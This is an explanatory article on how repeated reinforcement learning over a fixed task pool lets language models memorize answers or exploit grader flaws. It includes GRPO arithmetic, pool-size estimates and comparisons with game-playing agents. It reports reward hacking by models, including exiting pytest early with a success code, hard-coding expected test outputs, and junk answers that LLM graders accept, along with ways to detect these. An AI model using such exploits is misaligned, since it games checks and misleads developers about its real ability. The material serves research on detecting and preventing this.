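# Repeated training on a fixed set of reinforcement learning tasks, and the grader flaws that models memorize

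## Task pools, epochs and automatic graders

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. It helped produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, and spending on it has grown fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

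The training problems come from a finite collection, and long runs go through it several times. A model trained repeatedly on the same problem with the same grader can raise its score without improving at the intended skill. It may memorize the answer, learn that an incorrect program passes the tests for one problem, or learn what the grader tends to accept on any problem. How soon this happens may depend on the number of problems, their order, and whether the developers replace them during training.

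### One training step

The model in training is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output. The task pool is the finite set of problems used in the run. At each step, the software draws tasks from the pool, typically a few dozen to a few hundred. The policy writes several complete attempts at each task, often 8 or 16, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the software picks each word at random according to the policy's probabilities.

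A grader, often called a verifier in papers, then gives each rollout a numerical score. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the grader returns 1 if it marks the solution correct and 0 otherwise. The update makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and the others less likely, and the next step starts with a slightly different policy.

The way graders assign a 1 or a 0 varies a good deal by subject. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes several graders used in a single run. For mathematics, software extracts the final answer and uses a symbolic algebra package to compare it with a stored reference answer, called the answer key. For code, software runs the submitted program on test cases. For instruction-following, small functions check each constraint in the prompt, and for open-ended chat, a second language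 model scores the response between 0 and 1. The mathematics and code graders check only the end product.

All of these graders make mistakes. In *INTELLECT-3*, a report on a 106-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues found that rule-based checking rejected a non-negligible share of correct mathematical answers. They therefore had a second model re-examine every answer that the rules rejected. Answers that the rules wrongly accept never reach the second model, so this step doesn't catch those errors. Test cases can also be wrong. For several of the coding datasets in *Olmo 3*, language models wrote both the solutions and the tests. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. The remaining tests therefore agree with the model-written solution, which is usually but not always correct.

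Most current runs turn rewards into updates with some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage: its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With n rollouts on a task and rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

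Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) ÷ (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other 6 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the successful rollouts and lowers it in the failed ones. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go. In the Olmo 3 runs, a token in a successful rollout earns no further push once its probability has reached 1.272 times its old value.

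The formula does not depend on how a rollout earned its reward. If one of the two successes came from sound reasoning and the other from a lucky guess, every token in both gets +1.73.

When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing that time, so many teams discard such groups. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails, so *Olmo 3* leaves the division out. Without it, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25. Khatri and colleagues tried three versions of the normalization and saw similar performance, so the choice may matter little for average scores, but it could still matter for a rare exploit that the policy finds once and then meets again on later passes.

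### How often real runs repeat their tasks

An epoch is one full pass through the task pool. A visit is one occasion on which the run draws a given task and the policy attempts it. On average,

visits per task = steps × tasks per step ÷ pool size

Each visit produces a group of rollouts, so a task visited 18 times with 16 rollouts per visit is attempted and graded 288 times.

The number of tasks per step can be hard to determine because papers report a "batch size" that sometimes counts tasks and sometimes counts rollouts. With 16 rollouts per task, confusing the two changes the estimate of repetition sixteenfold. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained coding models on 1,461 competition problems with a "global batch size" of 64 and either 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. They do not say whether the 64 counts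 problems or rollouts, and the two readings give very different amounts of repetition.

| Run | Pool size | Tasks per step | Steps | Visits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Think 7B | 104,869 | 64 | 1,400 | 0.9 |
| *Olmo 3*, 3.1 Think 32B | 104,869 | 128 | 2,300 | 2.8 |
| *Olmo 3*, RL-Zero 7B | 13,314 | 32 | 2,000 | 4.8 |
| Senghaas and colleagues, 106B | about 72,900 | 256 | about 600 | about 2 |
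| Khatri and colleagues, 8B, mathematics | about 52,000 | probably 128 | 7,400 | about 18 |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | 1,461 | 64, or 2 to 4 | 500 | 22, or 0.7 to 1.4 |

The Olmo 3 figures are the most reliable because the report lists unique prompts per batch separately from rollouts. The row for the 3.1 model assumes that the batch size stayed the same when the team extended the run. For the 8B mathematics run, Khatri and colleagues give a batch size of 2,048 and in one place call these prompts. Elsewhere they list the same number beside their standard batch of 768, which is 48 tasks with 16 rollouts each. So 2,048 most likely counts rollouts, which would mean 128 tasks per batch. If it counted prompts, the run would have visited each task about 290 times. The pool for the 106B model adds up the tasks in five subjects but leaves out software engineering tasks, because its report does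 not give their number.

These figures are averages, and filtering makes the number of visits vary between tasks. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a task once the policy passes it at least 90% of the time, and Senghaas and colleagues drop one at a pass rate of 100%. The remaining, harder tasks are then visited more often. The Olmo 3 system keeps drawing tasks until it has a full batch in which every task has both passed and failed attempts, so it attempts more tasks than the table shows.

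Other recent runs are towards the upper end of the range. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports checkpoints after 1, 5, 10 and 15 epochs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a 13.3-epoch run on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that a program meets its specification. That run made roughly 200,000 verifier calls with 8 rollouts per task, so its pool would have contained somewhat under 1,900 tasks if nearly all the calls went to training rollouts.

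Developers have reason to repeat tasks, because further passes can improve a model's scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 across runs after one epoch, mostly because some runs had not yet learned the response format. From the fifth epoch on, code and mathematics scores were similar across the runs. Extending the 32B Olmo 3 run from about 0.9 to 2.8 visits per task raised its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell by five points.

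A fixed pool also leaves little alternative to repeating tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, using more compute means running more epochs. Their longest run kept improving on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same dataset, staying close to the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. So visiting each task many times does not by itself ruin a run, at least as measured on new tasks with the same kind of checker.

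### Three failures and the measurements that reveal them

Repetition could feed at least three distinct failures.

In answer recall, the policy links a problem to its stored answer and produces that answer without deriving it. This exploit is task-specific, since the answer to one problem earns no reward on the next. Flawed test cases allow another task-specific exploit. If the tests for a sorting problem never include a repeated number, a program that mishandles repeats will pass, and each time training returns to the problem, it can reinforce the faulty program. Fitting the grader's consistent errors is a shared exploit, which works on many tasks because the same grader flaw affects all of them.

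For a given length of run, a larger task pool should slow recall and test-case exploits, because both require return visits to the same task. A shared exploit requires only repeated encounters with the grader, which can come from different tasks, so a low number of visits per task is weak protection against it. The 7B Think run in *Olmo 3* visited each task less than once on average, yet its graders scored at least 700,000 rollouts, divided among a handful of grader types.

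To tell the failures apart, an evaluator can vary the tasks and the grader separately.

| | Training grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Reveals none of the three; this is the training reward itself | Reveals test-case exploits and shared exploits; a correctly recalled answer still passes |
| New tasks | Reveals answer recall and test-case exploits; shared exploits still pass | Reveals all three, but cannot separate them on its own |

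Developers most often check a model by setting some tasks aside and scoring its answers to them with the training grader, because this takes little extra work. This check cannot detect exploits that work on both the training tasks and the new ones, since the same grader rewards them in both cases. The new tasks also need to be about as hard as the training tasks, or a drop in score could mean only that the new ones are harder. Khatri and colleagues deal with this by holding out a random sample from the same dataset.

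Hu and colleagues show how a second grader can reveal cheating that the training grader misses. Their training grader ran each submission inside pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and a submission could cheat by ending the process with a success code before any test had failed. For auditing, they wrote a stricter grader that calls the submitted function in an isolated process and compares the returned values itself. In the runs whose system prompt described such exploits, the pass rate rose under the training grader but stayed near zero under the strict one, so the training reward alone would have looked like rapid learning.

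Their strict grader was only partly independent, however, because it reused the same test inputs and expected outputs. In a second set of runs, where the models had learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents, two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict grader. The paper attributes those passes mainly to hard-coding, meaning code that returns the expected outputs of known tests instead of computing them. Catching hard-coding requires new test cases as well as new grading software. Similarly, a second mathematics grader that uses the same answer key will repeat every error in the key.

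New tasks can fail to stop a model from exploiting graders, even when they look quite different from the old ones. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders. Both models learned to exploit the graders, and this tendency carried over to held-out environments with a different structure. They seem to have learned something closer to a general habit of looking for exploits than a single trick.

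### Overfitting and over-optimization

Writers often confuse two older ideas that apply here, overfitting and over-optimization. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes them by what the measurements show. In overfitting, the model memorizes its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those examples and falls on held-out ones, with both measuring the same thing. In over-optimization, the model improves even on held-out examples, but only at a proxy, the measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a better proxy score no longer means the model is closer to the real goal.

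The standard demonstration of over-optimization, which Lambert recounts, is a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model (a network that scores responses) to stand in for the true goal, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimized a policy against only the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. The fall was later and more gradual when the small model was bigger. In a related test, Anthropic split its human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. Scores from the second model reveal quirks that the first learned from its own half of the data, but probably not biases present in both halves.

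In the two-by-two table, comparing training tasks with new tasks tests for overfitting, and comparing the training grader with an independent one tests for over-optimization. Recalling a correct answer is only overfitting, while using an exploit that works across tasks is only over-optimization and could arise in a run that never repeats a task. Exploiting one task's flawed tests is both, because the flaw is a defect in the proxy but exploiting it raises the score only on that task. Work on repeated training therefore has to consider both overfitting and over-optimization.

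Published evidence often doesn't show which of the two is happening. In the Dafny run, reward on the validation tasks stayed below training reward on average and peaked at 0.581 at step 430. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses both terms for what happened after that peak. Since the same verifier scored both sets of tasks, the gap in reward is evidence of overfitting but doesn't show whether the verifier was a good proxy. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while the pass rate on held-out tasks from the training dataset kept rising. The models may have fit the dataset's style of problem or the checker, and testing them on new tasks from the same source can't show which.

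A comparison in *Olmo 3* has the same ambiguity. Runs on a single subject reached higher training reward than the run on the full mixture but did no better on outside benchmarks. The report suggests that mixing subjects may prevent some exploitation of the graders. That may be right, but a single-subject run also draws on a smaller pool of tasks. With the same batch size and number of steps, a run on only the 30,186 instruction-following tasks would use each one about three and a half times as often as the mixed run does. The higher reward could come from extra practice, memorized tasks or a better fit to one grader. Telling these apart would require testing on both the training tasks and new ones with an independent grader.

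## How repeated visits reinforce a rare exploit

A task-specific exploit usually starts as an accident. Suppose a programming task asks for a count, and the correct count is 0 in every test case, so a program that just prints 0 will pass. The task is hard, and the policy's genuine attempts to solve it almost always fail, but roughly one attempt in a thousand prints 0. Repeated visits to the task can turn this accident into the policy's standard answer, because each visit is another chance for the policy to print 0 and for the update to reinforce it.

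### From one lucky rollout to the next visit

If each rollout uses the exploit with probability p, and a visit produces n rollouts, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this formula to finding correct solutions, but it also applies to finding exploits. With p = 0.1% and n = 16, the chance that at least one rollout finds the exploit is 1.6%. On nearly all other visits, every rollout fails and the policy learns nothing from the task.

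When the exploit appears, one rollout earns 1 and the other 15 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the exploit's advantage is 0.9375 ÷ 0.242, or about 3.87. Each failure gets about −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards have only two values, the advantage of a success is the square root of failures divided by successes, which here is √15. A success would have an advantage of 1 in a group with 8 successes, and only 0.26 in a group with 15.

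The exact advantage depends on the implementation. Some versions of GRPO compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which lowers 3.87 to 3.75. In runs that skip dividing by the standard deviation, such as the Olmo 3 runs, a lone success gets 0.94 and a success in an evenly split group gets 0.5. The lone success then gets about twice the advantage of the other, instead of about four times.

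A task can have a small overall influence even when one of its rollouts has a large advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a task's total push equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the contrast between its successful and failed rollouts. For the same contrast, a group with one success in 16 pushes about half as hard as an evenly split group, because the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5. But all of the upward push goes to the one successful rollout, so if that rollout is an exploit, the visit reinforces only the exploit.

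The exploit's advantage is this large only because the honest attempts fail. If 8 of the other 15 rollouts had solved the task properly, it would have been 0.88. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report results consistent with this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce, at set rates, junk answers that some language-model graders accept, such as a lone "{". They then trained it on mathematics problems, using these graders. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. They estimate that an accepted junk answer had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

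The update then changes the policy's probabilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximation for this step, which in simplified form is

change in π(i | Q) ≈ η × π(i | Q) × Σⱼ π(j | Q′) × k(i, j) × Aⱼ

Here π(i | Q) is the probability of output i on task Q, and η is the learning rate. The sum runs over the outputs j on the task Q′ that the run is training on, Aⱼ is the advantage of output j, and k(i, j) measures how strongly an update on output j carries over to output i. The change is proportional to the current probability, so a common output gains more from a given advantage than a rare output does.

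This formula describes the average over many possible draws, but in an actual run, the effect of a rare behaviour depends heavily on luck. An exploit with probability 0.1% makes up a thousandth of all rollouts on average, but a sixteenth of the group on the visit where it appears. The policy gets no push toward the exploit for dozens of visits, then one about 60 times as large as the average would suggest.

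*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, simulates how a policy's starting point affects its training. In one simulation, the policy chooses between honest work, which earns 0.8 on average, an exploit that always earns 1, and an action with a lower reward. If all three start out equally likely, the policy moves to the exploit. If the exploit starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first and shifts to the exploit only if training goes on long enough. With small batches, some runs that were expected to learn honest work sampled the exploit early and settled on it instead. Geodesic cautions that these results don't prove the same thing happens in language models. The simulation also contains only one task, so it cannot show how the size of the task pool affects the outcome.

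The update also reinforces whatever else the lucky rollout contained. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked internal features of a model during 20 steps of GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Each feature's value was fixed for any given text, so a feature could become more common only if the policy came to favour texts that contained it. Features that correlated with reward at the start tended to become more common, though by varying amounts. An exploit could spread in the same way, and so could a harmless habit of phrasing that happened to accompany it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

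### Two pools compared

The smaller the task pool, the sooner the policy attempts the same task again. In a hypothetical example, one run uses a pool of 1,000 tasks and another uses a pool of 10,000. Each run lasts 2,000 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, for 256 rollouts per step and 512,000 in all. On tasks where an exploit works, each rollout has a 0.1% chance of using it.

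| | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per task | 32 | 3.2 |
| Steps between visits to the same task | about 62 | 625 |
| Chance of sampling a given task-specific exploit at least once | 40% | 5% |
| Average wait for its first appearance, if training continued | about 3,900 steps | about 39,000 steps |
| Average gap between appearances of a shared exploit | about 4 steps | about 4 steps |

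The 40% is the chance that an exploit with a 0.1% chance per rollout appears at least once in 512 rollouts (32 visits with 16 rollouts each), or 1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.40. In the large pool, a task gets about 51 rollouts on average, which lowers the chance to 5%. A shared exploit can appear in any of the 256 rollouts at each step, so it appears about once every four steps regardless of pool size.

The larger pool does not reduce the total number of accidental discoveries. Suppose 5% of the tasks in each pool have a flaw of this kind. The small pool then has 50 flawed tasks, and the policy finds the exploit in about 20 of them. The large pool has 500, and the policy finds it in about 25. But if a discovery comes halfway through the run, the policy visits that task 16 more times in the small pool and only once or twice more in the large one. With so few chances for reinforcement, the policy would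 not learn most of the exploits it finds in the large pool.

Pool size should therefore affect the timing of task-specific exploits far more than that of shared ones. This conclusion assumes that an exploit's probability stays fixed until the policy first samples it. It also assumes that nothing transfers between tasks, so k(i, j) in the formula above is zero whenever the two outputs belong to different tasks (shared exploits, by contrast, spread through transfer).

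Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Learning to print 0 on one programming task could make the policy more inclined to print constants on others, so a large pool could build up the habit without return visits. Training on other tasks could also weaken an exploit between visits, especially in the large pool, where the gaps are longer. And as the policy gets better at solving tasks honestly, the exploit may become rarer before the policy finds it, or its advantage may shrink. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models effects that carry over between coding prompts and finds that the initial rate of exploitation does not by itself determine the onset.

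If learning transfers between tasks, a larger pool could even reinforce exploits that work on many of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of a policy that can either learn separate skills for each environment or reason about how to obtain reward. In its main example, reasoning about reward transfers well between environments, while the separate skills hardly transfer. Above a critical number of environments, the policy ends up reasoning about reward. That number is higher when such reasoning is rarer at the start. The post calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It also assumes that training continues until the policy stops changing, so its result does not directly apply to a comparison of two pools over 2,000 steps. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that adding tasks protects against every kind of exploit.

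### How far one discovery goes

The calculation above gives the chance of finding an exploit, but a single discovery may have little effect, depending on how much one update changes the exploit's probability. The next table continues the illustration with the chance that an exploit the policy finds on one task at step 1,000 will appear on that task again before the run ends.

| Probability per rollout after the discovery | Chance on each later visit | Second appearance, 1,000 tasks | Second appearance, 10,000 tasks |
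|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unchanged) | 1.6% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 0.127% | 2.0% | 28% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | 22% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% | 91% |

The 0.127% row corresponds to an exploit that depends on one token and becomes 1.272 times as likely in one update, the most that the clipping rule of the Olmo 3 runs allows. The rule applies to each token separately, so an exploit that depends on ten tokens could become about eleven times as likely in one update, which is roughly the 1% row. Clipping limits the change only roughly, and many updates probably change the policy much less.

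Pool size matters most when an exploit needs several rounds of reinforcement and only the small pool provides them. If updates are small, most discovered exploits become rare again even in the small pool, and only a task that the run visits hundreds of times is at much risk. If one update has a very large effect, a single return visit is nearly enough to make the exploit common, so the large pool loses its advantage.

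Measurements by Lyu and colleagues suggest that a single update reinforces an exploit only weakly, at least for shared exploits. Their runs used 256 rollouts per step, and the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a junk answer before that answer took off. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rollouts per step, times the probability that the starting policy produces the pattern, times the share of cases in which the grader accepts it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before a pattern took off.

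The shared exploit in the illustration is rewarded about 0.26 times per step if the grader always accepts it. At that rate, collecting 234 to 804 rewards would take about 900 to 3,100 steps, though probably fewer in practice because the rate rises as training reinforces the exploit. So a shared exploit that appears every four steps could still need a large part of a 2,000-step run to take hold, in either pool. Applying these counts to other models and graders is speculative. Lyu and colleagues also had to use fine-tuning to raise the exploits' starting rates, which were otherwise too low for exploitation to set in.

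At its starting rate, an exploit that works on only one task would earn far fewer than 234 rewards. The policy attempts each task in the small pool only 512 times in the whole run, which gives 0.5 expected rewards. But all of those rewards would apply to the same prompt, and the exploit only has to become the policy's usual answer to that prompt, so it may need far fewer. The junk answers in these experiments worked on many problems, so the counts don't show how many rewards a task-specific exploit would need.

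### Groups in which every rollout earns the same

A task gradually stops contributing to training as the policy gets better at it. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n rollouts in a group earn the same reward is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For 16 rollouts, this is close to zero at p = 50%, about 19% at 90%, and 85% at 99%. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum, in which training concentrates on tasks that the policy solves only some of the time.

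Once the policy prints 0 on nearly every attempt at the counting task, all 16 rollouts usually earn 1. The task then stops reinforcing the exploit, but it doesn't discourage it either. The exploit stays unless training on other tasks happens to undo it or the developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Filters that drop tasks with a high pass rate, like those Khatri and colleagues use, also stop further reinforcement of an exploit that has already taken over, but they don't correct it.

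The tasks that still give a signal then account for a growing share of it. Suppose a pool has 30 tasks, a run draws 8 per step, and 24 of the 30 always produce uniform groups. An average step then contains only 1.6 informative tasks, always from the same six. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, a step would still average 1.6 informative tasks, but they would come from a set of 200. A peculiarity in one of the six tasks, such as a faulty test, would therefore affect much more of the run than it would in the larger pool. A system that redraws to fill its batches, like the one for Olmo 3, would visit those six tasks even more often.

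The remaining tasks are also likely to be the ones that reinforce exploits most strongly. Easy tasks with sound graders soon stop providing a training signal because the policy solves them every time. Hard tasks, and tasks whose graders reject correct answers, can stay almost entirely unsolved, and a rare exploit gets its largest advantage on these tasks.

Rewards with several parts can also reinforce wrong answers. *LightningRL* (2026) trained a language model that produces several tokens at once, with one reward for accuracy and another for speed. When every rollout in a group was wrong, the rollouts differed only in their speed rewards, so the update favoured fast wrong answers. The paper reports that this often leads to reward hacking. To prevent it, the training left out groups whose rollouts earned nearly equal rewards. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed.

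Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, may have met an extreme case of lost signal, though they report a failure to learn, not an exploit. They used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with a larger language model grading the responses. Their first run used only 30 prompts. At 8 prompts per step for 300 steps, it visited each prompt about 80 times and showed no learning. They then enlarged the pool to 1,000 prompts, which works out to 2.4 visits each.

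Latif and colleagues attribute this to the groups becoming uniform. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so all eight responses to such a request could easily be clean refusals with full reward. After enough visits, most prompts would no longer provide a training signal, and the few that still did would dominate the updates. Latif and colleagues did not report how many groups had zero advantage, and they present this as an explanation of what they saw, not a measured breakdown. They add that their trial runs with different pool sizes did not have matched budgets, and that the results do not show that GRPO always fails on small datasets.

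Even training on the larger pool of 1,000 prompts did not detectably improve the model's responses to held-out requests. Without the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time and the untrained model 15.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model did learn something under training conditions, since its reward on validation prompts, with the system prompt in place, rose from about 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150, then fell. The reported unsafe rates for the smaller pools were 21.3% with 30 prompts, 23.7% with 50, 19.5% with 100, 17.4% with 500 and 16.6% with 800. These all exceed the untrained model's rate, so training on small pools may have made the model less safe, although the settings were not matched, which makes the comparison loose.

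Latif and colleagues also trained on the 30 prompts with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the whole model and moves towards the versions that score best. Combined with a pull towards the original weights, it lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%, so the prompts did contain something to learn. An evolution strategy compares versions of the model, so it can still learn when every response to a given prompt earns the same reward. The result fits the explanation of uniform groups, but the evolution run also generated 90,000 responses against 19,200 for GRPO, and each method had only one reported training seed.

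## Game-playing agents trained on a fixed set of levels

Before RLVR became common for language models, researchers used video games to study how trained policies memorize their tasks. The policy, usually called an agent in this work, sees the screen, chooses an action such as a joystick move, and earns reward when it scores. Each level is a task, and each attempt at a level, called an episode, is a rollout. Software can generate as many levels as an experiment needs, so researchers could vary the size of the task pool without changing the rest of the training.

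### Memorized action sequences in Atari games

The usual test at the time was the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, and in the original version of the environment each game starts from the same state, so the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by replaying a good sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

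Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute that does this deliberately. It keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried. After each game it works backwards along the path it has just played and updates the value of each action:

value of action a after history h = reward for a + γ × (best value recorded at the next point)

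A history is everything that has happened in the game so far, and γ discounts later rewards. The Brute gives untried actions a value of minus infinity. It needs to try an action only once, because the result never changes. In the next game, it follows the best path it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorized sequence soon goes wrong. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network agent that reacts to the screen, after 50 million frames of play.

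| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of the five deterministic games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than about 11%. Starting each game from a random position is a weaker remedy because the game is still deterministic after that.

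### Mazes with correct and flipped rewards

Sticky actions prevent an agent from doing well while ignoring the screen, but a neural network can memorize in a less brittle way. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on pools of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 small mazes and tested them on new ones. The agent had to collect the objects with positive rewards, avoid those with negative rewards and then pick up a key that ended the episode. The best possible score was 2.1.

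In a second set of runs, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability. The flips stayed the same each time a level was repeated, so an agent could learn them only by memorizing the level. The test mazes kept their normal rewards. The table gives training and test scores on the simplest mazes, averaged over the three agents with the best training scores in each setting.

| Training levels | No flips: train / test | 20% flipped: train / test | 50% flipped: train / test |
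|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With correct rewards, agents reached a perfect training score on every pool, so that score did not show which agents had learned to solve mazes. The gap had nearly closed at 1,000 levels. Mazes with tunnels were harder, and closing the gap on them took more than 1,000 levels.

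The runs with 20% of rewards flipped are the closest thing in this literature to a task pool with some wrong answer keys. Agents trained on 1,000 levels fitted nearly all of the flipped rewards and did poorly on new mazes. With 10,000 levels, they fitted fewer of the flipped rewards, and their test score rose to 1.5. The larger pool seems to have led the agents towards learning the rule that held in most levels. When half the rewards were flipped, no rule held in most levels, and the agents still memorized a good deal.

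Even with the pool of 10,000 levels, agents repeated each level many times. The learning curves run to about a billion steps, and an episode lasts at most 200 moves. If each step is one move, the agents played at least 5 million episodes, or an average of at least 500 per level. With correct rewards they still did perfectly on new mazes, so this repetition did no visible harm once the pool was varied enough.

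Zhang and colleagues also checked whether sticky actions, where the software sometimes repeats an agent's actions, could expose agents that had memorized their levels. The method failed because agents trained on 10 levels kept high scores on those levels. One such agent, trained on tunnel mazes, recovered from each small disturbance and finished the maze, but it collected nothing when it started from a different square of the same maze. Adding randomness to a familiar task is therefore a poor substitute for testing on new tasks.

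### Generated levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Testing agents on new levels requires a supply of levels, and commercial games have few. One early benchmark split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but agents struggled to generalize from so few. The alternative was procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed. In an early example, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single Zelda level came close to the maximum score on it but often did worse than random play on other levels. *PlayTrain* (2026), a system for generating games, credits that work and the later Procgen benchmark with introducing a proper split between training and test environments.

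Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure the effect of pool size. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. They trained agents on pools of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million time steps. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million episodes, and the second column below is based on the assumption that the others played as many. The scores are the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

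| Training levels | Episodes per level | Simple network: train / test | Deeper network: train / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 250 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 98.1 / 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

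The deeper network's gap shrank to less than one point at 8,000 levels, while the simple network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. The number of levels needed depended heavily on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of the training mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The gap in that game closed only at about 128,000 levels.

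On CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The test score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. The paper's explanation is that a large pool contains levels ranging from easy to hard, and skills learned on the easier ones help with the rest. A large enough pool can therefore improve the training score as well, even though the agent sees each level less often.

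When agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, standard methods against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights and randomly masking parts of the image, narrowed the gap between performance on the training levels and on new ones. Making the agents take some random actions during training helped more than any of these. None of the methods fully replaced training on more levels.

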